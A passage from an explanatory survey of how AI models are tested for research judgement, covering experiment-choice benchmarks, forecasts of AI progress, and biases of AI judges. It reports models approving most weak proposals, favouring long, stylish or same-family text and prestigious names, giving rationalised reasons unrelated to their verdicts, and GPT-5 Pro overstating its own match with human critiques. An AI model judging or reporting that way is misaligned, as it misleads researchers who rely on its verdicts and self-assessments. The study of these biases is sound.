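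Models were also worse than the experts at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for an improvement.

Opus 5.5 did best on TasteVal but was not the most original model in rTaste. In rTaste, 10 of its 65 experiments went beyond the paper with an idea that wasn't obvious, compared with 42 of 70 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the AI reviewers recommended a larger study more often for Opus 5.5's experiments than for GPT-6.1 Sol's. Getting the most out of a given problem and coming up with an unusual question seem to be at least partly separate skills, and it isn't clear which one a laboratory should want more.

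### Predicting a result without the experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and spend the time on one with a less certain outcome. Sherburn's team tested whether models can make such predictions, using 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs. They gave a model the task, the earlier experiments in the run with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, and asked it to predict the new score.

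The team divided each prediction's error by the typical change in score between one experiment and the next. If scores in a run usually moved by 2 points and the prediction was off by 1, the error is 0.5. Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an average error of 0.61. No forecaster could get below about 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. The best models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21, and the average error has been falling by about 0.05 a year. If that trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

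Prediction of scores has improved much more slowly than the multiplier has grown, so it probably explains only a small part of that growth. Models may instead have become better at thinking of promising experiments, or at learning from the results. More thinking between experiments also seems to help. When the team made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while an experiment ran, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the increase could be due to chance. In those runs, it often wrote down a numerical prediction first and listed the conditions for stopping the experiment early.

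### The multiplier in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters care about research taste because computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. The post on *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, since a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. It quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, which argues that hardware shortages would soon slow research without better choices of experiment, even if AI wrote all the code.

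Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into one such forecast, the AI Futures Model. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that better taste alone would make each round of progress faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. Sherburn calls these figures "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They depend on the assumptions that the trend since December 2025 will continue, that it carries over from experiments on one processor to the enormous ones at a frontier laboratory, and that models are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at solving them. TasteVal provides no evidence for the last assumption, and the modest rankings in rTaste are a reason to doubt it.

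A multiplier of 2 also means reaching the same result in half the time on the same processor, not in the same time on half as many processors. These differ because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra processors only allow more experiments per round.

The online comment *Research is exploration* questions whether taste is fixed. On this account, researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and it becomes less useful as research moves into areas where the old lessons no longer hold. A model trained on thousands of papers about today's methods might therefore choose experiments very well until the methods change, and would then need new experiments of its own to catch up.

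## What the tests share, and how to tell judgement from surface cues

All these tests compare a model's choices with a reference standard, and in nearly every test something simpler than judgement could explain part of the best score. The table compares the main cases, but because the tests use different scales, it can't show which is hardest for models.

| What the model judges | Reference standard | How people do | Best model result | What else could explain it |
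|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues: payoff of a new board game | Beginners' estimates, or best play | R² of 0.82 between two halves of the people | GPT-5, R² of 0.82 with best play | Likeness to familiar games |
| Mishra and colleagues: interest of a competition problem | Ratings by 63 people | R² of 0.72 between halves | R² of 0.78 | Difficulty, and one trivial sum in the set |
| Wang and colleagues: the better of two social replies | Verdicts of three experts | One rater matched 84% | 45% | Always answering B |
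| Cooper and colleagues: philosophical arguments | Mostly expert ratings | Estimated ceiling of 91 | Claude Opus 5, 73.6 | Length and signs of machine authorship |
| Baig and colleagues: the better AI safety proposal | One researcher's preference per pair | 77% | Claude Fable 5, 60% | Luck |
| Hall and Myers: political science questions | Graders' choices against published work | Graders often disagreed | Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly won | Luck, or tastes shared with AI graders |
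| Trehan and Chopra: a project's next step | The authors' own suggestion | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, 76% | Similarity to the project |
| Gong and colleagues: a management pitch | Tier of the journal that published it | Experts' majority vote, 41.6% | Qwen3-4B after training, 59.2% | The subjects each journal covers |
| Zhong and colleagues: what a field should do next | Papers from 2026 | Papers matched 11–14% of one another's ideas | Under half the human level | Vague proposals |
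| Kanke: the best of an agent's five experiments | AI auditors who saw the results | No human raters | First choice right in 38% of rounds, against 20% for guessing | Order of writing, and safe experiments |
| Sherburn: the next experiment on a fixed problem | Measured score | Best expert attempt counts as 1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2.30 | A score after every run |

### Opinions, behaviour and measurements

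People's opinions may be the only standard for a question such as whether a game is fun. But if surface cues sway the raters, a model with the same weakness will score higher. Raters are probably easier to sway when they rush. A reader of Baig and colleagues' announcement objected that neither the researchers nor the models could form a considered opinion, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models apparently couldn't search the web.

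A field's behaviour reflects thousands of decisions, so one hasty rater has less effect. But a model can learn what is fashionable in the field instead of what makes a paper good.

Wording can't sway a measured result, but somebody has to decide what to measure, and a model can do well by choosing experiments with predictable results. Kanke's study is a mixed case, because the experiments produced real results but AI auditors decided how much those results were worth.

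Models compare best with people when they are scored against measured results rather than opinions. GPT-5's payoffs were much closer than people's to the payoffs from best play, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on Sherburn's test. This may be because people's opinions are a poor guide, in which case models judge better than opinion-based scores suggest. In the study by Si and colleagues, for example, reviewers preferred a model's ideas until researchers tried them out. But it is at least as likely that models do well on these two tasks because the tasks are the closest to ordinary problem solving.

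### What would count as judgement

A high score doesn't show how a model reached its verdicts. Genuine judgement should also meet four conditions that researchers can test:

- the verdict changes when a relevant fact changes;
- the verdict stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes;
- the skill carries over to new kinds of problem;
- the verdicts predict something that nobody used to build the test.

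Ullman's altered stories tested whether models respond to relevant changes, and the reworded dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues tested whether they ignore irrelevant ones. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both with research proposals. The researchers inserted a severe mismatch between the hypothesis and the experiments into 100 sound proposals. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and only 1% of the altered versions, although it often missed subtler flaws. Hiding method names and other identifying phrases, which should not affect the judgement, changed the models' overall results by about one percentage point.

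An overall approval rate can hide changes in individual verdicts, because it stays the same if 50 proposals lose approval and another 50 gain it. Counting the changed verdicts is better. Suppose a model changes its verdict after 80 of 100 relevant edits and 10 of 100 irrelevant ones. The difference, 70 percentage points, is a simple measure of how well it distinguishes relevant edits from irrelevant ones. A model that approves everything would score 0, as would one that changes its verdict after every edit.

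Relevant changes are easier to write when researchers know what would follow from them. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) uses videos from story games with branching plots, which show what would have happened if a character had acted differently. It reports that eight models recognised intentions fairly well but struggled with questions about alternative events. They often relied on whatever stood out in the picture, or on general expectations, instead of the consequences in the game.

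The evidence on whether judgement carries over to new cases is mixed. Tong and colleagues' citation judge worked in fields left out of its training. But the models that best matched people's interest in competition problems did no better than other models on model-written problems, and rankings on Wang and colleagues' social test changed with the setting.

Few researchers have checked whether models' verdicts predict anything outside the test. For TASTE, researchers could carry out both projects in each pair and see which one taught them more. The outcome used for such a check should not depend on the same cue as the original one. For example, if a model trained on citations also predicts downloads, that is weak evidence of judgement, because famous laboratories get more of both.

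### Does it matter how the model reaches its verdict?

Some researchers score only the final output. Wang and colleagues told raters to judge a character's final words and actions, regardless of the reasoning that produced them. In a pilot, the models' free-form reasoning had digressed and backtracked so much that raters struggled to find the parts they were meant to assess. Trehan and Chopra also scored only the final choice.

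There is a good case for this approach, because users act on the verdict and people can't fully explain their own judgements either. An unfamiliar process may also work well. For example, the Intuitive Gamer and tree search estimate a game's payoff very differently, and each is useful for some purposes.

Nobody can test every situation in advance. Haas and colleagues give this as a reason to test moral competence, and it is also a reason to look at how a model reaches its judgements. Collins and colleagues ask whether language models play out matches internally without writing them down. This matters because a model that plays out moves should cope with a game unlike any it has read about, while one that relies on analogies may not.

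These positions are closer than they seem. If two processes differ in a way that matters, their results should differ in some case, so knowing the process helps researchers decide which cases to test. Varied tests on new material are probably enough for most uses, but they are less reassuring when a mistake would be serious and the dangerous cases are too rare to appear in a test. Researchers would then want evidence about the model's internal workings, like the evidence Sahin and colleagues obtained by changing the activity of particular components in a small model.

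### Length, style and text by other models

AI judges tend to favour answers in certain positions, and longer answers even when shorter ones are clearer or more accurate. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews the evidence and adds that judges may overlook faulty reasoning if the final result is right. Models trained specifically as judges have similar biases.

AI judges also respond to style. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes studies in which they preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and were swayed by attractive formatting and appeals to authority. In another study it cites, AI judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, but people did not. This could be a serious problem in judging research proposals, because an honest proposal often has to admit that the experiment might fail.

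Some judges favour text written by models from their own family, perhaps because its style is familiar. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which evaluates research proposals written by AI agents, found this bias negligible for Qwen3.6-27B and larger for Claude-4.8. The bias can also extend to AI text in general, since *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models rate AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones.

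Other evidence is more favourable to AI judges. In *IdeaScientist*, two experts scored 50 proposals and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, and the researchers conclude that AI judges are a reasonable substitute for experts. But an average of two people is less noisy than one person. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, that expert's correlation with their average would be about

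0.56 ÷ √((1 + 0.56) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.63

The AI judges were therefore somewhat worse than a third expert would have been, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

*InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities, such as importance and novelty. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.57), except on soundness. This is good evidence that a recent model can tell better AI-generated ideas from worse ones. The test included no human ideas, so it doesn't show whether the model would judge them fairly. If the model scored every AI-generated idea a point too high, the correlation would be the same.

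### Approving almost everything

The clearest problem Ho and colleagues found also concerns soundness. They selected 1,099 papers from 35,209 submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026, choosing those on which reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. A model reduced each paper to its hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. They then used the original reviewers' soundness scores to class 641 proposals as sound and 458 as weak.

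Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. Under a standard prompt, they approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. They also judged the proposals under a stricter prompt, with instructions to reject any that were not clearly strong. The last column shows the difference between the two approval rates, in percentage points.

| Models and prompt | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Difference |
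|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 38.6 |

On average, the strict prompt made models approve far fewer proposals of both kinds but didn't help them tell the two apart. Claude Opus 4.6 did get better at telling them apart, while GPT-5.4 rejected everything. A laboratory that prompts a model to be stricter therefore also has to check whether it still approves good proposals.

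Ho and colleagues found that larger size didn't remove the approval bias, because a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters approved more weak proposals than one with 2 billion (80.8% against 69.0%). But the larger model was better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. Its approval rate for sound proposals was 92.8%, against 71.8% for the smaller model, so the gap between the rates for sound and weak proposals grew from 2.8 to 12.0 points.

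One objection is that the original reviewers saw the papers' results, which the models did not. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labelled unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't measure how often a second expert would have approved what the first one rejected.

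The problem also appears outside machine learning. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* gave three models the same rubric as human researchers and found that the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, whereas experts rated weak ideas harshly. Telling a model to answer as a particular scientist, described through that scientist's own ideas, helped in most settings but made its novelty ratings less accurate.

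Pairwise tests such as TASTE hide this bias because a model has to reject one proposal even if it would approve both. An agent that decides for itself whether to start a project doesn't have to reject any.

### Disagreement about novelty

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested AI judges on research questions. They worked backwards from 746 computer science papers to the questions each had addressed. Several models then read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own.

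For 50 of these cases, two experts and two AI judges decided whether the authors' question or GPT-5.5's best question was less obvious. The experts did not know where each question came from.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second expert | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

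The first expert and Gemini agreed on only 22% of cases. They would have agreed on about 19% by chance, given how often each preferred each side, so nearly all the disagreement comes from their opposite overall preferences. The two experts agreed on 60% of cases and would have agreed on about 49% by chance. They therefore shared a general preference for the authors' questions but agreed only a little better than chance about which questions were exceptions.

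The scoring also favoured the model. The AI judges scored all six questions together, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher than the authors' one. If all six were equally good and scores never tied, the model would win five times in six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for AI text than it seems. The experts' verdicts are harder to dismiss, because they compared the authors' question only with the model's best one and still usually preferred the authors'. Gemini had worded the authors' questions too, so the experts weren't simply responding to human prose.

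The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one earlier paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues suspect that AI judges reward the language of a research gap, such as a claim that nobody has studied a topic, without checking whether the gap matters. When they asked Gemini to rate how closely a question was tied to its source, from 0 to 3 with higher scores for narrower questions, it gave the authors' questions 0.47. Even the broadest questions from each model averaged between 1.00 and 1.55. Gemini could recognise the fault when asked, but didn't give it enough weight when judging whether a question was obvious.

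### Names, institutions and prestige

A paper's authors shouldn't affect a judgement of its quality. In a 2025 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, four small models acted as reviewers for a leading economics journal. For 330 papers, the researchers removed the authors' names, replaced them with invented names or those of famous economists, or changed the institutions. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) reports that the models favoured prominent male authors over prominent female ones, and elite, American and British universities over others. It marks these details as needing a second check. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, are now old.

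Reinstein and colleagues also describe a system in which AI agents compared conference papers in pairs. It identified highly cited papers better than ordinary ratings did, but showed signs of favouring established institutions. Trehan and Chopra avoided citations as a standard because earlier research had linked them more to the visibility of authors and laboratories than to quality. If the system does favour established institutions, that bias may therefore have helped it identify highly cited papers.

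Newer models may behave differently. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to review research, plans in its *Grant Proposal* to test whether a model's ratings change with authors' names, institutions or a phrase such as "my paper". Adding the phrase checks whether the model flatters its user.

### Reasons that don't explain the verdict

A model's explanation may not reveal which cue it used, because models can give reasons that had little to do with their verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* calls this rationalisation, and cites work in which judges that preferred fluent but inaccurate answers justified the choice by praising the text's surface features.

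Researchers can expose such reasons by changing one detail and keeping the rest the same. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same proposal twice, once with a famous university on the cover and once with an unknown one. If the model gives the famous university's proposal a higher score for its "more rigorous method", that reason must be wrong, because the method is identical. A single pair of answers might differ by chance, so the researcher would have to repeat the test many times. The Unjournal plans to compare justifications in roughly this way.

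A model can also raise most of the right criticisms and still give a study an odd rating. In The Unjournal's early pilot, human experts rated a study of forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, meaning better than half of comparable work. GPT-5 Pro rated it at the 87th, although its review seemed to mention 88% of the main human criticisms. It may have given those criticisms less weight. However, GPT-5 Pro also measured the overlap itself, and it was too generous. It counted a general worry about whether the results would apply elsewhere as a 75% match for a specific flaw, the use of information from the wrong period. The 88% therefore overstates how well the model understood the study's problems.

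Models' explanations are still useful for suggesting which cue to test. In TASTE, the models' written reasons suggested testing the motivating question. But an experiment, such as hiding that question, gives much better evidence of whether a model relies on that cue.

### A length cue in 100 pairs

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of proposals, and experts prefer the longer one in 70. The table shows three judges that each agree with the experts 70% of the time. The first always picks the longer proposal. The second is a skilled judge that ignores length and has a 70% chance of agreeing with the experts on any pair. The third picks the longer proposal in a random half of the pairs and uses the skilled judge's method in the rest.

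| Judge | Longer proposal preferred (70 pairs) | Shorter proposal preferred (30 pairs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Skill only | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Half length, half skill | 85% | 35% | 70% |

Suppose the longer text wins in 70 of 100 pairs. A model that always picks the longer text scores 70% overall. So does a model that is right 70% of the time regardless of length, and so does one that uses each method half the time. Their scores differ on the 30 pairs with a shorter winner, where they get 0%, 70% and 35%. Giving the two groups of pairs equal weight also separates the models, with averages of 50%, 70% and 60%. Researchers could check for any cue they can measure by reporting the score on the pairs where it points the wrong way.

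Thirty pairs give only a rough answer. A judge with 70% accuracy would usually score between about 53% and 87% on them. That is precise enough to rule out reliance on length alone, but not a small preference for it. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. If the longer winners were usually much better than the alternatives and the shorter winners only slightly better, even a judge that ignored length would score higher on the longer group. A gap between the groups therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the model used length.

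Ho and colleagues checked for a length cue differently, by building simple rules that judged proposals by their length or by the number of experiments or risks they listed. The rules rejected too many sound proposals, while the models approved too many weak ones. Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't relying on such features. But the direction of a rule's errors depends largely on its cutoff. A rule that approves proposals over 800 words becomes more lenient if the cutoff drops to 400. Comparing scores on proposals of similar length would be more convincing.

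### Controls and what they cost

| Cue | Control | Limit of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Show each pair in both orders | Cancels the bias but adds no skill |
| Length | Balance the pairs, or pad the shorter text | The extra words may describe a useful safeguard |
| Style, or text from the judge's own family | Rewrite everything in one style and use judges from several companies | The rewriter adds its own style, and judges may share a bias |
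| Names and institutions | Remove or swap them | The subject may reveal the laboratory |
| Similarity to the context | Balance the pairs | A good next step should fit the project |
| Difficulty | Vary the amount of calculation but keep the idea | Challenge is part of what makes a problem interesting |
| Readiness to approve | Make the model choose between two, or count both kinds of error | A forced choice can't show that neither is worth doing |
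| Memory of later events | Use items newer than the model | Older data may still show which subjects were becoming popular |

Removing a cue can also remove part of what makes a proposal good. Suppose researchers cut every proposal to 200 words to stop models from rewarding length, and the best proposal loses a 150-word passage on how to rule out an obvious alternative explanation. It may no longer be the best, and a model that now prefers another proposal could be right. The experts' ratings of the full versions no longer apply, so the researchers need new ratings of the shortened ones.

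An author's reputation shouldn't affect judgements of how important a research question is, but a team's record does affect its chance of answering the question. A funder who hides the names gets a fairer judgement of the question but loses some information about whether the project will succeed. Scoring the question without names, and then scoring the team separately, would keep both the fairer judgement and the information.

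Balancing the pairs also uses up data quickly. Only 32 of Trehan and Chopra's 80 pairs could be kept when balancing for similarity. If balancing for each of three cues discarded the same share, 1,000 pairs would shrink to 64 (1,000 × 0.4³). Editing proposals avoids this loss, because researchers can make many versions of each one that differ in a single respect.

Edits can create new cues, though. A severe flaw inserted into a finished proposal may be easy to spot because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, which could explain part of the fall in GPT-5.4's approval rate from 77% to 1%. Researchers could test this by inserting an equally abrupt but harmless change into other copies and checking whether the model still approves them.
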